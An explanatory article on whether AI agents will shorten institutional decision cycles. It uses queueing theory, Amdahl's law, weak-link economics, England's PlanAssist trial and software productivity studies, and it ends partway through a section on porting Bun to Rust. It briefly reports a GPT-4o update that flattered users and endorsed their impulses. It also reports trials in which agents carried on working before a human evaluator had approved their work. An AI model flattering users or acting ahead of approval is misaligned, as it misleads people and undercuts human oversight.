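# Will AI speed up how institutions decide and act, or will bottlenecks persist?

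## What a decision cycle is and why its speed matters

A decision cycle is the series of steps an organization takes from noticing that something needs doing to doing it. People gather information, draft a proposal, review it, approve it and carry it out, and sometimes somebody appeals. Companies, agencies and courts all work roughly this way, and they often take months over matters that need only a few days of work. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can now do some of these steps in minutes. People disagree about how much this will shorten the whole cycle. The answer matters for more than efficiency, because a shorter cycle also leaves people less time to stop a decision.

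People who expect a large speed-up often cite stories like that of Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google. In January 2026 she wrote that she had described a problem in three paragraphs to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that within an hour it had generated what her team had built over the previous year. Vendors claim similar speed-ups for business decisions in general. Salesforce, a software company that sells agents, promises "No handoffs, no waiting, no missed windows" in its article *No More Waiting*. The article gives no before-and-after timings, and it describes execution in the new system as "one click away", so a person still has to start it.

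Dogan soon narrowed her claim. According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), she explained that Google had built several versions during the year without finding a clear winner, and that the agent had produced a toy version from the ideas that survived. In her original post, quoted by Willison (2026), she also wrote that "not everyone is aligned" at Google on which option to take. Some of the year therefore went into learning what worked and into disagreement among colleagues, whereas the agent started with those lessons and didn't have to persuade anyone.

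In *Most Enterprise Agentic Projects Are Doomed*, the consultants Grogan-Avignon and Wang (2026) describe the opposite case. Their team built an AI application for a large corporation in about two weeks, but getting it into production took another twelve months because the teams for infrastructure, security, data governance, applications and the company's central AI gateway all had to agree. This is one project at an unnamed client, and the consultants are paid to change how such clients work. But a designer interviewed for *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) described a similar problem on a smaller scale, saying that permission to use AI tools sometimes arrived in the seventh week of an eight-week project.

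Both stories can be true, because they time different steps. Dogan timed the drafting. The consultants' twelve months began when the drafting was over.

### One decision, step by step

A change to a car part illustrates the whole cycle on a small scale. Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Managing the Process of Engineering Change Orders*, studied such changes among the engineers who developed heating and air conditioning at a large carmaker. In their main example, a prototype test shows that the rubber water pipes in the engine compartment leak when hot.

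The engineers begin by gathering information. Someone logs the fault, defines its scope and names the people responsible. They meet the colleagues who design the neighboring parts, discuss possible causes, and reproduce the leak under controlled conditions to confirm that they understand it. In the drafting stage, they work out alternative designs, discuss them with suppliers and manufacturing staff, and write a recommendation, which the industry calls an engineering change order. For the review, a simulation group tests the design on a computer and accountants check what it will cost. The project manager then approves or refuses the change. To execute the decision, buyers order the redesigned pipe from the supplier, who makes it along with the next round of prototype parts, and the engineers test it when it arrives.

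Inside a company, the appeal is informal. If the manager refuses, the engineers come back with another design, and if the new pipe leaks too, the process starts again with a new change order. For public decisions, the appeal is usually formal, and an applicant or neighbor who objects can ask a higher office or a court to review the decision.

Each activity at the carmaker took between half an hour and a few days. Terwiesch and Loch estimated that the activities took no more than ten days in total, even with some repetition. Yet some changes took several months, and a few took a year.

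### Working time and elapsed time

The ten days are working time, the hours that someone or something spends on a case. The months are elapsed time, the calendar time from the start of the case to its end, including all the waiting. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends that government offices track both. EPA's *Lean Government Metrics Guide* (2014) defines a permit's elapsed time as running from the day the application comes in, even if it is incomplete, to the day the applicant has the permit. EPA calls working time divided by elapsed time the activity ratio. In its example, 1.5 days of work in a 30-day process make a ratio of 5%.

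EPA's figure is only an example, but studies of real offices have found ratios not much higher. Terwiesch and Loch report that waiting took up to 90% of the time at the carmaker, and they cite a study of aircraft manufacturing in which useful work filled 8.5% of the time. O'Reilly's *Measure Process Efficiency* describes a company that took 120 days to produce an advertisement, of which 15 days were useful work. Over six months, the company cut the total to 60 days by reorganizing the process, without AI.

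In *Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders*, Loch and Terwiesch (1999) built a simplified model of the carmaker's approval process to find out what causes the waiting. In the model, each week twenty changes arrive at irregular intervals and everyone works 40 hours.

| Step | Working time per change | Average elapsed time, in office hours |
|---|---|---|
| Design proposal | 2 hours | 3 |
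| Computer simulation | 1.5 hours, plus set-up | 25 |
| Cost check (runs alongside approval) | 45 minutes | 1 |
| Project manager's approval | 10 minutes | 20 |
| Ordering of parts | 45 minutes | 8 |
| Whole process | about 5 hours | 56 |

A change that requires five hours of work therefore takes almost a week and a half. The model doesn't include refusals, which would make it take even longer.

The long wait at the simulation step is a queue. One engineer does all the simulations and is busy 92.5% of the time, so work piles up whenever several changes arrive together or one turns out to be hard. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait:

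waiting time / task time = ½ × (variability of arrivals + variability of tasks) × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the engineer's time that is already taken, and each variability is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Loch and Terwiesch set both variabilities at 1, a reasonable value for irregular office work. The wait is then nine times the length of the task when u is 90%, and nineteen times when u is 95%. Because the wait rises so steeply with u, a small cut in the engineer's load can shorten it a lot. In the model, shifting some data preparation to other engineers reduces the simulation engineer's load to 80% and the time at that step from 25 hours to 8. An AI system that took over the same preparation could plausibly have the same effect, so speeding up work sometimes saves far more waiting time than working time.

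The project manager's approval takes ten minutes, but the manager considers changes only at a weekly meeting, so the average change waits half a week for it. An agent that wrote every design proposal instantly would save about three of the 56 hours, but it would not shorten the wait for the meeting. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up part of a process cannot save more time than that part took. The carmaker could still let managers approve changes outside the meeting. Loch and Terwiesch saw some managers approve changes on the spot while walking around the engineers' cubicles, which shortened the wait without making the engineering any faster. Using agents for the engineering does not determine when someone with authority will be available. As *Harder Than the Task* (2026) points out, an organization full of agents still has to settle who holds the relevant knowledge,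 who may override whom, and who can sign off.

Speed is a clear difference between AI systems and human organizations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, numbers and quality of thought. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* places corporations closest to the kind based on numbers, because they do more than one person can, but their members still read, meet and decide at human pace. AI agents aren't limited to that pace. In trials reported in *Relic* (2026), agents continued with other work while a human evaluator was still deciding whether to approve what they had done.

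### What slowness costs and what it protects

A slow cycle delays repairs as much as benefits. The pipes in the prototype keep leaking until the change order gets through. Terwiesch and Loch saw known problems stay open for over a year, by which time the engineers had lost their sense of urgency. Long delays also meant that many changes were open at once and interfered with one another. The eventual fixes cost more too, because the company had already made tools and neighboring parts to fit the old design. EPA uses the term "black hole" for a tangle of loops and handoffs in which a case can sit for years.

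For the applicant, nearly all of this is waste, and the usual measures count it that way. EPA defines useful time from the point of view of the "customer", the person who receives or benefits from the result. If a company wants a permit for a chemical plant, the customer is the company. A neighbor may need three weeks to find the notice, read the plans and write an objection. Because she isn't the customer, those weeks count as idle time, even though they are the only time she has to do this. Connecticut's *Lean Metrics Guide* comes closer to accounting for her, with a separate category for time that adds no value for the customer but that a statute or regulation requires.

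Companies have their own reasons to go slowly. Grogan-Avignon and Wang complain that large firms take too long, but they grant that telecoms and utilities added layers of control because one bad software release can take down national infrastructure.

However, delay protects the people affected only if they can see what is coming and someone has the power to act on what they report. A file that lies unread on a desk for three months gives outsiders no chance to object, because they don't know it exists. A short pause at the right moment can be more useful than a long delay that nobody outside can see. *Relic* describes an interface that can halt the agents while a person reads the evidence, and during that pause the whole operation runs at human speed.

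### The correction window

How much delay is enough depends on how long it takes to put things right. The correction window, W, is the time left over to stop or undo a harm:

W = H − (D + C + E)

H is the time from the first visible sign of an action until nobody can undo its harm. D is the time people need to detect the problem, C to decide on a remedy, and E to enforce it. The formula is this reference's own shorthand, not an established measure. It fits best where harm becomes irreversible at a definite point and detection, decision and enforcement happen in sequence. Where harm builds up gradually, even a late remedy can prevent some of it.

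A 2025 update to ChatGPT illustrates the parts of the formula. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because early users seemed to like it, and it did not announce the update in advance, so outsiders saw no sign of it until the release. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, so D was about three days. C took hours, as staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage. E was about 24 hours, the time it took to fully restore the previous version, starting on Monday.

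The whole correction took about five days, which is quick, but OpenAI had unusual advantages. A single company watched the product, made the decision, ran the servers and still had the old version. The widespread complaints before the rollback, described in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), also gave it a lot of unpaid help in detecting the problem. But H varied between users. If the model talked a user into a rash decision on the Friday, and the user acted on it that evening, the rollback came too late for them.

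Most remedies involve more parties and take longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company replaces an old product and moves its customers' records to a new system, deleting the originals as it goes. The first visible sign comes when the company moves the first customers, and 180 days later it overwrites the last backup, so H = 180. Customers need 60 days to notice that records are missing and trace the cause (D). A regulator needs 90 days to decide that the company must restore them (C) and 20 more to make it comply (E). The three steps take 170 days in total, which is 10 days less than H.

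Now suppose AI agents do the migration, and the last backup disappears after 80 days instead of 180. The customers and the regulator take as long as before. W is now 80 − 170 = −90, so the remedy comes 90 days after the last copy is gone.

To catch up, the three corrective steps together would have to shrink from 170 days to 80. Instant detection would still leave 110 days. If enforcement were instant too, the regulator's 90 days of deliberation would still make the remedy ten days late. A temporary order could save the records without a faster judgment on the merits if the regulator could make the company stop deleting them within 20 days of the regulator learning about the problem. The regulator could then take its 90 days to decide.

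## How one slow step limits the whole process

At the carmaker, an agent that wrote design proposals instantly would save about three of 56 hours. Amdahl's law generalizes this kind of estimate. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, while the rest, which must run in sequence, takes as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to an office where a case passes from desk to desk.

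### Amdahl's law

Take a process whose steps follow one another and that lasts a time T from start to finish. AI speeds up some of the steps. They make up a share p of the elapsed time, and they now run s times as fast. The remaining steps still take (1 − p)T, while the accelerated ones take pT/s instead of pT:

new time = (1 − p)T + pT/s

Dividing the old time T by the new time gives:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

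As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the total speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p). This limit is set by the steps that AI doesn't speed up, so making the AI faster can't raise it.

| Share of elapsed time that AI accelerates (p) | Total speed-up if those steps run twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
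| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

The carmaker's design proposals take up about 5% of the elapsed time, so even an infinitely fast agent would make the whole process only 1.06 times as fast. At the other end of the table, raising p from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so the last few slow steps matter a great deal. Timing an agent's draft against a human's measures s, but how much faster the institution decides depends at least as much on p. People can easily overestimate p because it is a share of elapsed time, not working time.

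### Home extensions in England

A homeowner in England who wants to build an extension or convert a loft often needs permission from the local council, where a planning officer assesses the plans. Councils receive around 350,000 planning applications a year, and nearly 70% are householder applications like these, according to the UK government's June 2026 press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is paying £8.2 million for an AI tool, now called PlanAssist, to help with them. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud are developing it with Faculty, a British AI company.

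According to OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, a Spanish news report on the project, the tool first checks that the applicant has sent all the necessary documents and drawings. It then compares the proposal with local and national planning rules and with restrictions on the site, such as orders that protect particular trees, and looks for objections from neighbors. Finally, it drafts a report with references, which the officer can edit before deciding.

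Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils began testing the tool in May 2026. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, an article for Google DeepMind, say it cut assessment times by "up to 58%". According to OKdiario, the company also says that officers approved more than 70% of the tool's reports without changes. Twelve more councils are joining for a year of trials on live applications, and the government wants to offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027.

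All of these results come from the organizations behind the project. OKdiario found no independent evaluation and no published sample size, measurement method or error count. It also noticed that Google DeepMind gives 58% as a maximum in one paragraph and as an average in another. The 70% figure does not measure accuracy, since an officer may approve a report that is wrong. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), by the architecture practice Urbanist Architecture, says omissions are a particular difficulty because a report can look complete even if the tool never mentions a restriction.

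Even if the 58% is right, it is a cut in officers' working time, while the government's target is for elapsed time. In *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), MHCLG says it wants to halve processing times for householder applications from eight weeks to four. Suppose, for illustration, that assessment takes up 10% of the eight weeks, or 5.6 of 56 days. A 58% cut would then save about three days. Assessment would have to take up 86% of the eight weeks for the same cut to halve the total.

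Officers probably spend far less than 10% of the eight-week process working on a simple case. MHCLG's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025) reports that other planning software saved officers 40% of the time they spent validating and assessing householder applications. In the London borough of Lambeth, the saving was 35 minutes per application, so the two tasks had previously taken about an hour and a half. An AI system that did both instantly would shorten the eight-week process by about an hour and a half.

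The four-week target could still be achievable if applications spend much of the eight weeks waiting for a busy officer, as at the carmaker's simulation step. But MHCLG also wants officers to spend the time saved on complex applications, such as new housing. That may well be a better use of it, but if officers fill every free hour this way, they will be as busy as before and a loft conversion may wait nearly as long.

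Some of the waiting has nothing to do with officers' workload. Urbanist Architecture lists consultation responses, revised drawings and final sign-off among the things that can delay an application. Neighbors in England normally have 21 days to comment. If a council has to wait for that period to end before deciding, the whole process takes at least three weeks, however quick the assessment is. A council could still meet the four-week target, but it couldn't meet the ministry's long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions" unless the government also shortened or removed the consultation.

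Amdahl's law also applies within the assessment step. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that officers review every line the prototype generates. A 58% cut leaves 42% of the assessment time. If officers spend most of that reading and weighing the evidence, a faster model will save them little more time. They could save more by reading less carefully, and a high approval rate may tempt them to do so.

### The cost disease and weak links

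Amdahl's law describes time, but economists have found a similar limit on costs and output. In the 1960s, William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker makes more goods every year. Ensembles still have to raise musicians' pay, because otherwise people would leave music for better-paid work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. As a growing share of spending goes to activities that improve slowly, productivity growth slows across the whole economy.

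The same problem can arise in an office. Suppose a case costs $100, half for drafting and half for an official's judgment. If AI cuts drafting costs by 90%, the case costs $55, and judgment makes up 91% of that. Another 90% cut in drafting costs would save only $4.50.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that the share of US business income paid for computing rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are now everywhere. The use of computing power grew, but not enough to make up for its falling price. They take this as evidence that computing can't easily replace the other things that production needs.

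They express the idea with a weak-link production function. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task i:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. If all tasks except one had infinite output, total output would equal only the output of the remaining task. In practice, the other tasks have finite output, so total output is even lower.

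Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Suppose a process has two equally important tasks with one worker on each, and AI takes over the first. With this value of σ, doubling the output of the first task raises total output by 25%. Multiplying it by ten raises the total by 34%, and making it infinite raises it by 35%. Most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, and further improvement in AI adds little until the output of the second task also rises.

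The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but it has some basis in economists' estimates of how easily capital can replace labor. One review of those estimates arrived at 0.3, while several newer studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because the estimates also include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. But the estimates describe whole industries or economies, so they don't measure how far a better draft can make up for a shorter review in a particular office.

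The paper then uses the model to explain past growth. Between 1950 and 2023, productivity in US private business, measured as output per combined unit of labor and capital, grew by 1.2% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of this growth would have disappeared if businesses had kept improving their machines but automated no new tasks after 1950. In their model, a business automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their data. They measured how many tasks businesses had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic".

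They simulate two cases for the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, annual growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. No real economy could have infinite income, so that date marks where the model breaks down and isn't a forecast of wealth. In both cases, automation produces more ideas, which allow more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

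The paper is a preliminary version from March 29, 2026, and warns that its numbers may change. Earlier that month, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted quite different figures from the same paper, with output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable after 2100. The mechanism is more useful for thinking about institutions than these dates.

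### Whether the slow steps stay slow

Neither Amdahl's law nor the weak-link model predicts how long a slow step will stay slow. The historical accounting suggests that bottlenecks move. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, and now one combine harvester does the work of dozens of people. If most past growth came from automating more tasks, there is little reason to assume that today's list of human tasks is final. Jones and Tonetti cite economists, including Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) and Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025), who take seriously the possibility that AI could automate both production and research and cause explosive growth. Machines would then produce both more machines and the ideas to improve them, so the slow growth of the human workforce would no longer limit output.

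Coey argues that the weak-link model makes this outcome look more distant than it may be. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, people would direct their research toward bottlenecks because fixing them could be profitable. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI systems. Its parameters are estimated from decades of data, but AI may change some of them, for instance by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work.

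Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, as a third way to perform a task alongside ordinary machines and people. Their number would grow with investment in AI, so they could directly relieve the shortage of human labor. AI could also make people faster at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines perform a task, whereas an officer with PlanAssist shares the task with a machine. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and he hasn't built one with these changes, so his points show where the estimates could be too slow without supplying better ones.

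His argument about incentives only partly fits planning. The government directed money at a bottleneck when it bought PlanAssist. But the tool speeds up officers' paperwork. It doesn't shorten the three-week consultation, because a rule gives neighbors that time to respond. Digital workers wouldn't shorten it either, unless the neighbors used AI to read the plans and the government then decided they needed less time.

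Institutions can also change the order of the steps. Amdahl's law, in the form above, assumes that each step waits for the previous one. When two steps run side by side, they take as long as the longer one. In an invented example, a council takes 7 days to check that an application is complete, then 21 days to consult neighbors, then 28 days to assess the plans, including the wait for an officer.

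| Arrangement | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| All steps in sequence | 56 days |
| In sequence, with assessment 58% shorter | 40 days |
| Assessment alongside consultation | 35 days |
| Alongside, with assessment 58% shorter | 28 days |

In this example, rearranging the steps saves more time than speeding one of them up. Doing both would cut the process to four weeks, plus a little time for the officer to consider objections that arrive on the last day. Assessing faster still would save no more time, because the consultation would then be the bottleneck.

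A rule change can also remove a step altogether, without AI. Since October 31, 2026, planning officers rather than elected committees must decide householder applications in England, according to the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore's *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions* (2026). Applications that would otherwise have gone to a committee no longer have to wait for a meeting. The firm notes that the change raises questions about transparency and democratic oversight, and that some councils are refusing to amend their constitutions to comply. The rule took effect just as the government was expanding the PlanAssist trial, so if decision times fall, it will be hard to tell how much the software contributed unless someone compares similar councils with and without it.

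Output can grow a lot before one remaining slow task limits it. In the two-task example, output rose by at most 35% because the worker on the first task had nothing to do once AI took over. If that worker moves to the second task and is equally good at it, output rises to 2.7 times its starting level. With ten tasks, nine of them automated and all ten workers on the last one, it rises to about 27 times. These figures assume that machines can do an unlimited amount of the automated tasks and that the workers can do the remaining one. Under those conditions, a bottleneck made of ordinary human work may ease once AI frees enough people to help with it.

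AI can speed up a planning department that is short of trained officers, but not if everything waits for one person with the authority to sign or for a fixed period, such as 21 days, to end. For forecasting, the reason steps are slow matters more than the number of slow steps. Institutions can use AI to speed up steps that are slow because too few people do them. If a step is slow because someone has set a fixed period or reserved the decision for a particular person, the institution must first agree to give that up.

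### Why harms may not wait for the slowest step

The weak-link argument applies to producing something useful, which requires every essential task to go right. Causing harm can be much easier because one failure may be enough. Michael Kremer, whose 1993 work Jones and Tonetti credit for the idea of weak links, used the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Thousands of its parts had to work, and the failure of a seal in one booster rocket destroyed it. A slow weak link can therefore delay AI's benefits more than its harms.

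In planning, for example, a family gets its extension only after the council has checked the application, heard the neighbors and given permission, and builders have done the work. If the builder is busy until spring, faster paperwork brings the extension forward by a few days at most. But using AI for the paperwork could cause harm before building starts. Urbanist Architecture warns that an AI-assisted report could expose medical evidence from an application to the public. Once the council publishes the report, other people can copy it, and removing the original may not remove the copies, so there is almost no time to correct the mistake.

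Automation can also repeat a mistake before anyone notices it. If the tool misreads a policy, it may apply the same reading across a council's caseload, and officers would have to find and reopen every affected assessment. A single officer can also repeat a mistake, but she handles fewer cases, and her colleagues may read the policy differently.

Some harms take longer. If the council wrongly approves an extension that blocks a neighbor's light, the neighbor loses nothing until the walls go up, so the builder's waiting list gives her time to challenge the decision. Slow steps protect people in this way only when they come between the decision and the damage. AI that shortens those steps leaves her less time to act.

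To repair a harm, people must detect it, decide what to do and enforce that decision, and the repair fails if any of these steps fails. A company can therefore cause damage with one automated step that takes a slow series of steps by people to put right.

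## What AI has done to the speed of work

Amdahl's law doesn't determine how much AI speeds up the steps it is used for. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2023, at first by timing people on single tasks, then by counting what workers and companies produce over months, and most recently by checking how much of that output reaches users. In the largest study to follow work from start to finish, most of the gain disappears before the end. The most detailed evidence comes from software, because programmers' tools record who changed what and when, and few other kinds of office work leave such a record.

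### Early experiments on single tasks

In an experiment published in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing assignments typical of their jobs and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time than the others, and evaluators rated the quality of its work 18% higher.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave about 5,000 customer-support workers an AI assistant that suggested replies. Some workers got it months before others, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The business school MIT Sloan notes that less experienced workers gained the most.

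Programmers got similar help from tools that suggest the next lines of code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments, in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave such a tool to a random group of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The experiments were noisy, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

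METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. With AI, tasks took 19% longer (plausible range 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

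All of these experiments tested tools that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. The experiments also measured working time or tasks completed, so they provide little evidence about how long a case waits before and after someone works on it.

### Why METR's experiment became harder to repeat

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many programmers used agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR again chose at random which tasks the developers could do with AI. The results were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among ten developers from the original trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

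METR calls these data an unreliable signal and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting issues that would take them 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on half of her tasks and 90% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. If she submits only the first half, the trial would measure a saving of 10%, although AI saves her 50% overall. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept some people away too.

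Agents also made it harder to say how long a task takes. Developers often did something else while an agent worked, and some found it difficult to report how much time they had spent on the task. An hour of agent work adds to the task's elapsed time but may take only a few minutes of the developer's working time.

METR is considering several new trial designs. It could assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but even more developers might then refuse to join. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, but then it would no longer be studying the work that developers choose.

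### Whole jobs and a whole company

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records. Users of AI chatbots estimated that they saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. The economists also compared workers who had adopted chatbots with others and found no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common.

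In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The firm measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

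The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of this increase would have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using Cursor or Claude Code with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The evidence that AI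 raised output at this company is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it did.

The gain also depended on the age of the repository. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. This is consistent with METR's earlier finding that AI slowed experienced developers on mature projects.

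The company was close to a best case, since it let developers spend as much as they liked on AI tools. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so engineers didn't reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But a count of pull requests doesn't measure how useful the changes were.

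### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on how more than 100,000 developers used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

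Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The increase was far smaller at stages closer to the user.

| What the researchers counted | Output with all three kinds of tool (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
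| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases, or versions packaged for users | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a version of the weak-link model. At each stage, developers have to combine the output of the previous stage with effort of their own, for instance to check it and fit it together. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by this factor:

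gain = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before. If θ is 0.75, a 1% increase in pull requests initially produces 0.75% more projects. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between the previous stage's output and human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed.

With that elasticity and an illustrative θ of 0.75 at the last two stages, the formula roughly reproduces the bottom of the table. When pull requests rise to 2.5 times their old number, projects rise to 1.5 times theirs and releases to 1.3 times. Even if agents produced unlimited pull requests, releases would rise to only 1.32 times their old number.

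The study is observational, and people may adopt an AI tool just as they begin a busy project. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their earlier activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They couldn't observe most of the software that companies build for internal use. However, the decline between commits and releases appears for each generation of tools, so it doesn't depend on one product.

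### Whether review, testing or demand explains the gap

Review is the best-documented bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their old number while reviewers grew to 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than similar ones by the same developer in the same month.

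The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, not by having reviewers work faster. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge and at least 73 hours in 2026. Average delays across the company fell only because a smaller share of pull requests went through that kind of review.

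The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate doesn't capture defects nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

Open-source projects also skip reviews. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests by people working with AI closed faster than those by people or AI alone, and usually closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in public repositories of AI developers, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

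Testing is harder to assess because neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues treat it as a separate stage. In their data, a change that waits for test results looks much like one that waits for a person.

Demand could explain why more releases don't lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four platforms. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Either many of the extra apps aren't good or people need longer to discover them. We can't tell which from the data, but faster review wouldn't help with either problem.

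Part of the gap may come from longer code rather than delay. AI makes code easy to write, so developers may produce more lines for the same result. He and colleagues found that pull requests contained more lines but didn't touch more files, and they suggest wordier code as a possible reason. If so, the 17-fold increase in lines greatly overstates how much extra useful work was waiting to get through review.

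### Porting Bun in eleven days

AI can shorten work much more when the task suits it. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage much of the memory by hand. Memory management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents under his supervision translated all 535,496 lines into Rust between May 3 and May 14, 2026.

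Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One copy translated a file, two looked for errors, and a fourth fixed them. Sumner watched the output for most of the eleven days. When the agents made mistakes, he usually changed their instructions instead of repairing the code himself.

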